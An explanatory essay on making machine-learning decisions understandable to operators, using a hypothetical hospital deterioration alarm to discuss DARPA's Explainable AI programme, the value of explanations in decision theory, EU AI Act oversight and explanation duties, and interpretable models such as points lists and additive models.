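# Making machine-learning decisions understandable to the people who operate the systems

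## Why operators cannot follow machine-learning decisions

Machine learning builds software from examples. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, such as refusing a payment if the account is empty. In machine learning, the programmer writes a formula with adjustable numbers, collects past cases with known answers, and runs a procedure that changes the numbers until the formula's outputs fit those answers. The finished formula is called a model. Banks use models to score credit, mail services use them to filter spam, and hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse. Nobody wrote the rule that such a model applies, and in a large model nobody can work out the rule by reading the numbers. This is a practical problem for operators, the people who act on a system's output and can accept, reject or correct it. They are usually neither the developers who built the system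 nor the people its decisions affect.

In a hypothetical hospital, an alarm uses each patient's breathing rate and blood lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues run short of oxygen) to flag patients who are likely to deteriorate. A nurse then decides whether to call a doctor. Of every 100 alarms, 70 are right and 30 are for patients who do not need a doctor. A nurse who calls a doctor for every alarm will therefore be right 70% of the time. She can do better only if she has some way to tell which alarms are false.

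### What the learned numbers are

To train the alarm, developers start with records showing past patients' breathing rate and lactate, and whether they deteriorated. The formula's adjustable numbers, or weights, begin at random values. The training procedure runs a batch of records through the formula, compares each output, a probability of deterioration, with what happened to that patient, and combines the errors into a single figure, the loss. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η(∂*J*/∂*w*), where *J* is the loss, ∂*J*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After many rounds, when the outputs fit the records about as well as they can, the developers freeze the weights. The procedure adjusts the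 weights only to reduce the loss and never checks whether a weight means anything to a person.

Most recent AI runs on neural networks, which are models that chain together many small units in layers. Suppose that one unit in the alarm computes

*h* = max(0, 0.2*b* + 1.5*c* − 8)

where *b* is breaths per minute and *c* is lactate in millimoles per litre. For a patient with *b* = 16 and *c* = 1, the sum comes to −3.3, so the unit outputs 0 and its lactate weight of 1.5 has no effect at all. For a patient with *b* = 30 and *c* = 4, the sum comes to 4, and each further millimole of lactate adds 1.5. The weight is the same in both cases and does something different in each. The unit's output then passes, multiplied by more weights, into further units that switch on and off in the same way. Nor is 1.5 a fact about lactate. Double the three numbers in the unit's sum, halve the weights that carry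 its output onward, and the alarm gives exactly the same answer for every patient.

So a person who has all the weights can recompute any output exactly and still be unable to give the nurse a reason, such as that lactate set off this alarm and breathing rate hardly counted. If the alarm had only those two inputs, a developer could run it on every combination of them and plot the results on a graph. Nobody can draw such a graph for a network with thousands of inputs. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes AI decisions that rest on thousands or millions of factors. It reproduces a well-known case in which researchers added an imperceptibly faint pattern to a photograph of a panda and an image recogniser changed its answer to "gibbon". The survey also points out that a system may make fewer mistakes than people do and still make some that no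 person would. An operator's experience of human error gives her little warning of those.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and complexity

People call systems opaque for several reasons, and the remedies have little in common. Jenna Burrell classified these reasons in *Big Data & Society* in January 2016. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) describes her categories of intentional secrecy, where a company or government protects its methods, and technical illiteracy, which arises because reading code is a specialised skill. DataEthics.eu's *New article how the machine thinks*, a short notice of Burrell's article, also points to the complexity of machine learning itself.

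These are easy to tell apart on the hospital ward. If the alarm's maker refuses to release the weights, a contract or a court order could force it to. If the nurse cannot read code, she could take a course or ask a colleague who can. But even with the weights and a doctorate in statistics, she could not turn a long chain of sums into a reason for this patient's alarm in the few minutes she has. A system is opaque in the strict sense if its operator cannot follow how it gets from input to output even with full access to it. Secrecy alone does not make a system opaque in that sense, since a company can keep a very simple points score secret. Weld notes that planning programs, which search through huge numbers of possible action sequences, also exceed what people can verify, so this complexity is not unique to learned models.

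The usefulness of an explanation also depends on who needs it. The alarm's developer wants fine detail because she plans to change the system. The patient wants a justification, and perhaps grounds for a complaint. Weld gives the example of someone who is told that he must have a kidney removed and asks why, even if he could not understand the full answer. The nurse must act on the one case in front of her. An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. For example, a developer's plot of how the loss fell during training does not help the nurse decide whether to call the doctor.

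### Interpretable models, explanations, and whether they are true

Weld describes two ways to deal with complexity. One is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation, such as an alarm that adds one point for fast breathing and two for high lactate. The other is to keep the complex model and add an explanation, which is anything shown to people to tell them why the system gave an output.

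How simple a model has to be depends on what the person must do with it. One proposed criterion is that a user can predict the model's output for a given input. Weld prefers a weaker criterion, that the user can predict how a *change* in an input would change the output and can reliably alter how the model responds. For example, a model might judge whether a review is favourable by adding up a weight for each word. A user couldn't add up thousands of weights mentally, but could look up one word's weight and see how leaving that word out would change the total.

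An explanation of an opaque system is separate from the system and simpler than it, so it may misrepresent how the system works, a risk that an interpretable model avoids. Weld says that such an explanation "inherently differs" from the way the system operates. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. Legibility is how easily a person can follow and check an output, whether or not it reports how the system works inside. If the alarm's screen shows "high lactate" when breathing rate drove the score, the message is legible but unfaithful. A printout of every weight would be faithful, but no nurse could use it. A nurse can judge legibility by reading the screen, but to judge faithfulness somebody has to experiment on the system, for instance by lowering the lactate value and seeing whether the alarm still sounds.

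Weld's remedy is to make explanations interactive, so that users can keep asking for detail until they are satisfied. That is a weak stopping rule, because users can be satisfied long before they are right. The survey itself reports a finding by the psychologist Koehler that merely presenting an explanation for a claim makes people think the claim more likely, and a finding by Lombrozo that people prefer a one-clause explanation even when a longer one is more probable.

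### Weld's case for systems that explain themselves

Weld had argued for this kind of dialogue a year earlier in *Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology. He noted that developers can program a model to refer cases to a person when its confidence is low, but a model can also be wrong with high confidence because its training examples had some regularity that the world lacks. For example, a dog recogniser trained only on brown and black dogs may confidently reject the first white dog. Weld calls these cases "unknown unknowns". The system does not flag them, so someone outside it has to find the error, and the natural next question is why the model made it.

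Davey observes that a doctor who uses diagnostic software did not train it and often misunderstands its limits. Weld therefore wanted a second system that would test the first, learn where it fails, and answer the doctor's questions about it. He also wanted machines to require approval before carrying out a plan unlike any human behavior they had observed.

In his example, researchers had jointly trained a network to recognise birds and write captions, so that a person could ask why it had answered "toucan" and read that the bird had a huge, colourful bill. This answer is easy to understand, but it may not reflect how the network identified the bird. A network that has learned how toucan captions usually read might mention the bill even if other features had led to the classification. Weld also told Davey that more interaction with a system rightly builds trust. That trust is justified only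 if the interaction exposes the system's errors. A nurse could grow comfortable with the alarm over a year of shifts and still be no better at identifying the 30 false alarms.

### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

By then the US military was already paying for research on the problem. Its research agency, DARPA, formulated the Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a site for explainable-AI software. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported that the programme was meant for intelligence analysts, who must know why an algorithm recommended some activity for investigation, and for people overseeing autonomous systems, who must decide how to use them on later missions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing to bidders that August, listed the questions such a user would ask a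 machine: why it did that, why not something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

The stated goal was that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Trusting a system appropriately means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that persuaded the nurse to act on all 100 alarms would therefore have failed, even though it increased her trust. Correction was a lower priority. Gunning put "(perhaps)" after it in the list of aims and marked it as extra credit in the evaluation.

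DARPA also assumed that more explainable models would be less accurate. A chart in the briefing sets accuracy against explainability, with neural networks at the accurate but hard-to-explain end and decision trees, which are chains of simple questions, at the other. The chart is labelled "notional" and plots no measurements. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that there "seems to be" an inherent tension between the two, though other researchers dispute this. The programme funded three ways of reducing this tension. Some teams altered neural networks so that the networks learned features people could describe or generated their own explanations. Others built interpretable models. Others left the model unchanged and inferred a simpler approximation of it by varying its inputs and observing its outputs.

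Eleven teams from universities and companies built systems that combined a model with an interface for explaining it. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. The test problems involved either sorting large collections of images, video and text for analysts or controlling autonomous vehicles and similar machines.

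Gunning and Aha held that only experiments with people could show whether an explanation worked. In their design, users did a task with the system's explanations on, off, or partly removed, and also with a good conventional system that offered none. Without the conventional system for comparison, a study could show that explanations help people use a system nobody would otherwise have chosen. The evaluators were to measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system. Each team picked its own test problem in the first phase, so its results do not compare well across teams.

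The programme's manager in its last year, Matt Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, summed up the results in July 2021. The studies had involved 12,700 participants, and several techniques had worked:

- Radiologists saw example X-rays, chosen to teach them how a classifier identified a collapsed lung. They could then predict the classifier's answers better than they could predict the condition itself.
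- A method that checks whether an image classifier is using the right evidence raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft.
- A person with an explanation tool did better than the automated systems of September 2020 at detecting models that an attacker had tampered with.
- Letting users give a self-driving system written advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

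The radiology result is a success in understanding the machine, but it does not show whether any patient got a better diagnosis. The bird result fits poorly with the notional chart because a tool made for explanation improved accuracy, though the underlying network remained as opaque as before.

Turek was more guarded about whether explanations help people do their work. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for them to add something, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual cases, where operators most need them. Turek reported each finding in one line, without effect sizes. About 85% of the participants did the experiments unsupervised, many presumably online, and volunteers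 in a study have far less at stake than a nurse on a ward.

DARPA evidently regards the problem as open. Its *AI Forge* (2026), the research guide for a new programme with the US National Science Foundation, states that interpretability methods "do not currently scale". Experts cannot study every model by hand, and automating the work risks producing fluent but unfaithful accounts that lead people to trust too much. The guide asks for explanations that suit particular user roles and for continuous checks that they are true. It adds that when a system plans, uses tools and updates its own memory, the operator needs a reason for a whole sequence of actions, a difficulty that the 2017 programme had met mainly in simulations and games.

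### When opacity makes a system unusable

An opaque system can still be useful. The nurse cannot follow the alarm's arithmetic, but she can walk over and look at the patient. Her concern is whether the system is intractable to use. It would be if its operators could not tell in time when it was wrong, could not correct it, or had to do more work checking it than it saved them. GovSignals, a site that sets out AI Forge's research questions, includes versions of the first two conditions but not the third. Its versions are whether people can detect emerging failures early enough to act, and whether they can establish what caused the failures and how to correct them.

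For the hospital alarm, any one of the three would be enough. The nurse might discover that an alarm was false only after the doctor had left another patient to respond. She might notice that the alarm keeps misfiring for people with chronic lung disease, who often breathe fast, but be unable to change it, so she overrides the same error every week. Or she might be able to identify every false alarm by recounting breaths and repeating blood tests, but spend twelve hours a week doing so when the alarm saves the ward only ten.

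## Setting out what the operator must be able to do

To make the hospital alarm usable, a developer must first decide what the nurse will do with the information on the screen. If the ward has too many false alarms, she needs help telling them from true ones. If the alarm keeps misfiring for patients with chronic lung disease, she needs a way to get it changed, which better warnings about false alarms would not provide.

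Researchers often skip this step. Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that the field treats explanations as valuable in themselves and checks them for properties such as fidelity to the model, without specifying which decision they should improve. They judge an explanation only by how much it improves people's results on a defined task.

### Six tasks an operator may have

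| Task | What to show the operator | How to measure success |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what the system will do | How the output changes when an input changes | Share of outputs she predicts correctly on new cases |
| Spot its errors | Evidence on whether this output is right, and the conditions in which the system tends to fail | Share of wrong outputs she catches, share of right ones she doubts, and time taken |
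| Override it | The likely result of each choice, the time left, and a control that works | Share of final decisions that are right, counted separately for cases where the system was right and wrong |
| Correct it | Which input or rule caused the error, and a way to change it | Error rate afterwards, on similar cases and on all others |
| Justify the decision to someone else | The reasons that produced the output, in words the listener knows | Whether the reasons survive an experiment on the system, and whether the listener can use them to find a mistake |
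| Learn from it | Patterns that hold in the world as well as in the model | Her accuracy on new cases with the system switched off |

Someone can predict an alarm without being able to catch its mistakes. A nurse might learn that the alarm sounds whenever lactate passes 3, predict it perfectly, and still not know which of those patients need a doctor. The radiologists in DARPA's programme likewise predicted a classifier's answers better than they predicted the condition itself. Prediction is a sensible goal for someone who has to plan around a machine, such as a driver who must know whether a car will brake by itself.

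A nurse who recognises a false alarm may still be unable to override it, because the ward's rules require her to call the doctor or because the system pages him automatically. Developers also have to count both correct and mistaken overrides, since a nurse who dismissed every alarm would catch all 30 errors but also ignore 70 patients who needed help.

Correcting the system affects later cases as well as the present one. For the lung patients, the nurse would need to see that breathing rate set off the alarm. The nurse would also need either a setting that raises the breathing threshold for one patient or a form for reporting the problem to a developer who can retrain the model. Someone must then check how the change affects other patients, since a higher threshold for everyone would silence some true alarms.

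Justification is the task that depends most on a faithful explanation. The nurse can spot an error using evidence unrelated to how the alarm works, such as a fresh blood test. But if she tells the patient's family that lactate set off the alarm, lactate must actually have set it off.

Operators can learn the wrong thing even from a faithful explanation. The alarm may reflect a habit of the hospital's staff, such as ordering lactate tests mainly for patients who already worry them. A nurse who learned that pattern could judge patients badly at a hospital that tests everyone.

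Once developers have picked the task, they can write it as a requirement with numbers. For example, of every 100 alarms on an ordinary shift, the nurse should dismiss at least 18 of the 30 false ones and no more than 2 of the 70 true ones, taking no more than two minutes over each alarm. A requirement like "Nurses should understand the alarm" is not very useful, because no test could show that the developers had failed to meet it.

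### Calculating the most an explanation can be worth

Before anyone runs a study with nurses, developers can calculate whether a proposed explanation has any chance of meeting such a requirement. Hullman and colleagues take the method from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. Developers list the actions open to the operator, the possible states of the world, and a payoff *u*(*a*, *s*) for taking action *a* when the state is *s*. They then imagine an ideal operator who knows how often each state goes with each thing she might see, and who always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If she knows only the overall odds, she has to use one action for every case, and her average score is

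*R*(∅) = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]

where E means the average over cases. If she also sees a signal *V*, she can choose a different action for each value *v* of the signal, and her average score is

*R*(*V*) = E over *v* of { maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V* = *v*] }

The difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅), is the value of the signal. Nobody using only that signal can do better than *R*(*V*) on average.

When the alarm sounds, the nurse can call a doctor or dismiss the alarm, and the patient either needs a doctor or does not. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Without further information, her best policy is to follow every alarm, which gives 70 right decisions in 100. Suppose the developers add a mark to any alarm that rests on a doubtful reading, such as a breathing rate from a loose sensor. The mark appears on 20 of the 100 alarms, and 18 of those are false. The other 80 consist of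 12 false alarms and 68 true ones. The ideal nurse dismisses the 20 marked alarms, follows the other 80, and is right 18 + 68 = 86 times.

The mark can therefore add at most 16 points for a nurse who has only the alarm and the mark. It could barely meet the requirement of 18 false alarms dismissed and 2 true ones lost. If the ward needed 95 right decisions in 100, no training or screen design could achieve that with this mark alone.

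The figure of 16 assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Dismissing the marked alarms saves 18 wasted calls and misses 2 patients who needed a doctor. If missing a patient is as bad as five wasted calls, the gain falls to 8. If it is as bad as nine, the gain is zero, and beyond that the ideal nurse ignores the mark and calls the doctor every time. When people cannot agree on the payoffs, Hullman and colleagues propose recalculating the value for a set of possible payoffs and taking the lowest result. The lowest result for the mark is zero, so the ward would learn more by trying the range of payoffs that its own doctors find plausible.

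An example in the same paper, in which a doctor decides whether to perform an invasive biopsy, shows how much the scores assigned to each outcome matter. A biopsy scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if the patient is healthy, while no biopsy scores −10 in either case. A biopsy is therefore the better choice only if the chance of disease is above 90%, and missing a disease scores the same as rightly leaving a healthy patient alone. An explanation that revealed a hidden disease would improve the score by 10 points, while one that prevented a needless biopsy would improve it by 90. A hospital that cared about missed disease would need different scores before it trusted the result.

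### Why explanations help people at all

Most explanation software computes its explanation from the model's inputs and output. An ideal operator who could already see both would gain nothing from the explanation, because she could infer the same things without it. In symbols, *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*), where *X* stands for the inputs, *Ŷ* for the model's output and *Z* for the explanation. Hullman and colleagues prove this with a theorem by David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can never make it more informative.

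Explanations of this kind can therefore help only because people fall short of the ideal. A nurse may misjudge what a combination of readings implies, and a display that highlights the important reading may help her judge more accurately. Or she may know the odds but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation may help her see whether the alarm is right this time. In both cases, she needs some knowledge of her own for the explanation to help. A person who knew nothing about lactate or the alarm's record would have no grounds for accepting or rejecting the message "high lactate", and would be better off with the probability that the alarm is right. The loose-sensor mark may be an exception. If it comes from sensor data that the nurse cannot otherwise see, it is new information and would help even an ideal operator.

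Ordinary explanations only help people use what is already in the inputs, so Hullman and colleagues cap the benefit of such explanations at *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅), the gain from using all the inputs perfectly. They calculate this for an estate agent who estimates house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. An ideal agent with those facts has an average error 24.2 percentage points lower than one who knows only the overall distribution of prices. If the ideal agent starts with a human's estimate of each price, the same facts lower the error by only 9 points, because the human estimates already contain much of the information. When operators are experienced, the smaller figure is the better guide to whether an explanation is worth building.

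Both figures stay the same whichever explanation the developers choose, so developers cannot use them to tell a good explanation from a misleading one. To do that, they have to calculate what each explanation conveys by itself, as with the mark on the alarm. The ceiling also applies only if the operator knows nothing beyond the model's inputs. A nurse may exceed it because she can see that a patient is grey and sweating, which the alarm's data do not include.

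The actual benefit is the operators' average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, and only an experiment can measure it. It can be negative if the explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the ceiling. Suppose nurses had been right on only 50 alarms in 100, which is worse than following every alarm, and the mark raised this to 80. The gain would be 30 points, although nobody using the mark alone could score above 86.

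### Applying the calculation to published experiments

Hullman and colleagues applied the calculation to data from two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews were favourable. A right answer earned 1 point in both.

The ideal operator is hard to simulate on text because each review occurs only once in the data, so a simulated operator could memorise the answer to each review and score 100%. The re-analysis therefore groups similar reviews and similar explanations into clusters. It estimates the odds for each cluster on half of the data and accepts a grouping only if the score on the other half is at most 0.01 lower.

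The deception study had several kinds of explanation. One showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one. Another highlighted the ten words that counted most in the classifier's answer, and a third highlighted ten words at random. The random version is a useful control because, if people gain as much from it as from the real highlighting, they are not learning anything about the classifier. Yet ten random words still contain some information about the review, so even this display may have some value to an ideal operator. The original dataset did not record exactly what participants saw, so the re-analysis had to recreate the displays from the published instructions.

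The sentiment data included the original displays and decisions. People saw the model's answer with words highlighted as evidence. Some of the highlighting came from human experts, and some came from software that explained the model's first choice, its first two choices, or a mixture that varied from case to case.

Calculating a ceiling for such studies helps separate two causes of a disappointing result. If the ceiling is low, an explanation could hardly have helped with the task, so the study shows little about how well people use explanations. If the ceiling is high and people still fail to improve, the problem is the display or their training. Hullman and colleagues suspect that some published failures come from tasks where there was little reason to expect people and models to complement each other.

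This ceiling is only an estimate. The ideal operator works with clusters, which lose detail, while participants read whole reviews. According to the paper, people who see the original material may therefore outscore the ideal operator. The paper also gives examples of decisions with no usable payoff or past record. One is whether to invest in an unusual start-up, since data on earlier companies may be a poor guide to a new kind of company. The difficulty is smaller for the alarm, but the ward would still have to agree on which patients had needed a doctor.

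### What the law requires for operators

The EU's AI Act makes some of these tasks a legal requirement for high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in hiring, credit and public services. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision on human oversight, providers must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it, and detect and address malfunctions
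- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt

This covers spotting errors and overriding them. It covers correction only weakly, since "addressing" a malfunction need not mean changing the model, and it leaves out justification and learning. The article also requires a provider to enable oversight "as appropriate and proportionate" without specifying, for example, how many false alarms a nurse should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses how to turn such wording into tests. Article 14 gives a number only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts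 on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what the provider must tell the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. A hospital could then learn that the alarm does badly on lung patients, if the developer had tested it on them. The instructions must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable". Under that wording, a provider could apparently sell a system without such features if people can interpret its output in some other way.

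These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Either date could apply to the hospital alarm, depending on how regulators classify it. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

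US law has a narrower test for medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. A points score that the nurse can add up would easily meet this condition. The condition would be hard to meet with a network that has thousands of inputs, and the message "high lactate" would not obviously help, since lactate might not be the real basis for the recommendation. Software that fails the test is still legal, but the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it as a device. Software could pass even if busy nurses never reviewed the basis for its recommendations, because the test requires only that they be able to.

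### Rights of the person affected

The law gives separate rights to people affected by decisions, but an explanation that satisfies those rights may be no use to an operator. A patient or loan applicant receives it after the decision and may use it to complain or appeal, whereas an operator such as a nurse needs help while she can still change what happens.

The European Commission's *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of output from most of the systems in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026.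 Probably few people can use the right yet, because the Omnibus postponed the Act's rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the exemption for systems already on the market seems to cover this right too.

Data-protection law gave Europeans a related right earlier. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's personal data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The right applies to decisions that a machine makes alone, so it would not normally apply when a nurse weighs up an alarm and decides for herself. US lenders have a comparable duty to give the principal reasons for refusing credit,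 and they cannot simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. On the ward, an equivalent message would tell the nurse that the alarm would not have sounded if the patient's lactate had been 2. That would help her predict when the alarm will sound, but she would still have to find out whether this patient needs a doctor.

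## Building a model whose decisions can be read directly

Developers who want an interpretable alarm must restrict it, before they train it, to a kind of calculation that the nurse can follow.

### Points lists and small decision trees

The simplest interpretable model is a points list, or scoring list. The training procedure still works from past patients' records, but it may choose only a few cut-offs and a small whole number of points for each. A list for the hospital alarm might look like this, with the alarm sounding at 3 points:

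| Reading | Points |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate of 25 or more per minute | 1 |
| Lactate of 2 or more | 2 |
| Lactate of 4 or more | 1 extra |

Suppose the alarm sounds for a patient with a breathing rate of 27 and a lactate of 2.4. The nurse reads down the list and adds 1 point for breathing and 2 for lactate. The total of 3 is just enough to trigger the alarm, so it would not have sounded without the breathing point. If the patient has chronic lung disease and breathes 27 times a minute even when well, the nurse has a reason to doubt the alarm. That reason would not apply to a patient with a breathing rate of 16 and a lactate of 4.5, whose 3 points all come from lactate.

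The cut-offs discard information. A patient with a lactate of 1.9 gets no points and one with 2.0 gets two, although they are in almost the same condition.

A person reads a decision tree by following one branch of questions to the answer, so the tree has to be short for people to use it on the spot. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children* developed rules for children with torso injuries and allowed fewer than ten logical steps so that clinicians could apply the rules in real time.

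Even a short tree can mislead. The points list above gives the same alarms as a tree that first checks whether the breathing rate is at least 25, then sounds the alarm at a lactate of 2 if it is and 4 if it isn't. For a patient with a breathing rate of 30 and a lactate of 5, the branch reads "breathing at least 25, lactate at least 2". That much lactate would set off the alarm at any breathing rate, but a nurse reading the branch would naturally conclude that fast breathing contributed. *No silver bullet* argues that interpretable models need explaining too, and points out that nobody has rigorously defined what an interpretable model is.

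### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the cut-offs with curves. Each input gets its own curve, and the model adds up the heights of the curves. Developers can also include terms for a few chosen pairs of inputs, for cases where the effect of one depends on the other. If *p* is the probability that the patient will deteriorate, the formula is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

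where β₀ is a starting value, *f*ⱼ is the curve for input *x*ⱼ, and *f*ⱼₖ is the term for a chosen pair. The left side, called the log-odds, is a way of writing a probability so that contributions can simply add up. Suppose the starting value is −3, which corresponds to a risk of about 5%. The patient's breathing rate adds 0.8, her lactate adds 1.5, and the pair term adds 0.3 because both are high together. The total is −0.4, or a risk of about 40%.

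The nurse would probably see only those contributions, while a doctor reviewing the alarm could look at the whole curve for lactate. The contributions are the actual terms that the additive model sums, whereas methods such as Shapley values have to reconstruct contributions for an opaque model by dividing credit among its inputs.

A model still becomes harder to read as the number of inputs grows. A model with 30 inputs has 435 possible pairs of inputs, which is more plots than a doctor will study, so developers keep only the pairs that improve the predictions most. The plots also help only if people know what the inputs mean.

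### The pneumonia case

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues published an additive model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use such predictions to decide which patients to admit. The model had 56 terms, and the term for asthma lowered the predicted risk. Doctors would expect asthma, a lung disease, to raise it.

The researchers checked the data and found that pneumonia patients with asthma had in fact died less often, most likely because hospitals treated them promptly and aggressively. The model had no input for how urgently staff had treated each patient, so the training procedure attributed the benefit of the treatment to asthma. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept such patients alive.

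Ordinary testing would not have exposed this flaw. Developers test a model on patients held back from training, but those patients came from the same hospitals. Asthma patients did well in those records too, so the flaw would have improved the model's test score. A neural network trained on the same records could learn the same pattern and spread it across thousands of weights. A developer could find it by switching asthma on and off in the input and watching the output, but she would first have to suspect asthma. The additive model has a separate term for asthma, which she could read without already suspecting a problem.

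Caruana had met the problem before, in a 1990s project where a neural network was the most accurate model for pneumonia risk but the team decided not to use it on patients. Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, had produced a rule that asthma lowers risk, and the team could not tell what else the network had picked up.

An additive model is also easy to repair. A doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw a curve by hand. Setting the term to zero would still underestimate the risk for patients with asthma, because asthma would then add nothing to the predicted risk. It might be better to add an input for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist, and retrain the model.

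Other plots in the model also looked odd. Predicted risk rose suddenly at age 86 and fell after 100, possibly because doctors treat patients of those ages differently. The doctors reviewing the model noticed these patterns because they conflicted with what they knew. They would probably have missed a false curve that looked medically sensible. Unlike a nurse answering an alarm, they also had time to study the plots before the model was used on any patient.

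### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She thought that explaining opaque models, often called black boxes, was likely to perpetuate bad practice. Her main reason was that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about it somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original.

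Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable*, quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who argues that explanations of a black-box system are either always right, in which case the system is no longer a black box, or sometimes wrong, in which case nobody can trust them.

Rudin's argument doesn't apply equally to all explanations, because an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. "This alarm would not have sounded if lactate had been 2" covers one patient and one change, and a developer can confirm it by running the alarm again with that value. An explanation that is occasionally wrong can also be useful, since the nurse already works with an alarm that is wrong 30% of the time. The argument is much stronger against an explanation that claims to summarise the whole model and that the operator cannot check.

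The argument also depends on how much less accurate the interpretable model would be. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says the field developed around low-stakes problems such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, where a single mistake hardly matters. For high-stakes decisions, it recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box, which it says most people never try. This is good advice even for someone who rejects the rest of the argument, because a developer who has built both models knows what she would give up by choosing one over the other.

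There are commercial reasons not to build interpretable models. Kayser-Bril says that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions that people can apply in their heads. He suggests that the law could require interpretable models at least where they perform as well as black boxes. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* also cites existing investment, the difficulty of building interpretable models, and a "myth" that black boxes do better, but acknowledges that, with plenty of data, deep learning can express patterns that traditional linear models cannot.

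Others think that requiring an interpretable model can sacrifice too much performance. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* maintains that interpretable models cannot handle many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. The force of that argument depends largely on how those results are measured. The pneumonia model did well on held-back records but would still have endangered patients with asthma. To justify an opaque model on Watson's grounds, a hospital would need evidence of how patients fared when doctors used it, not just a higher test score.

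Whether additive models can match the accuracy of neural networks seems to depend mostly on the inputs. They perform about as well when records contain a moderate number of meaningful measurements, as hospital records often do. On images, sound and text, additive models are much less accurate and also hard to read. A photograph, for example, reaches the model as millions of brightness values, and a curve for the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

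### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model tries to learn readable inputs from images. A neural network scores the image for a set of named concepts, and a simple final layer then decides from those scores alone. In an example from MIT News, a clinician might choose concepts such as "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" for recognising melanoma, a skin cancer. The final layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so a doctor can read it much like a points list. If she sees no brown dots, she can set that score to zero and check whether the answer changes. But she cannot follow how the network arrived at the score for brown dots.

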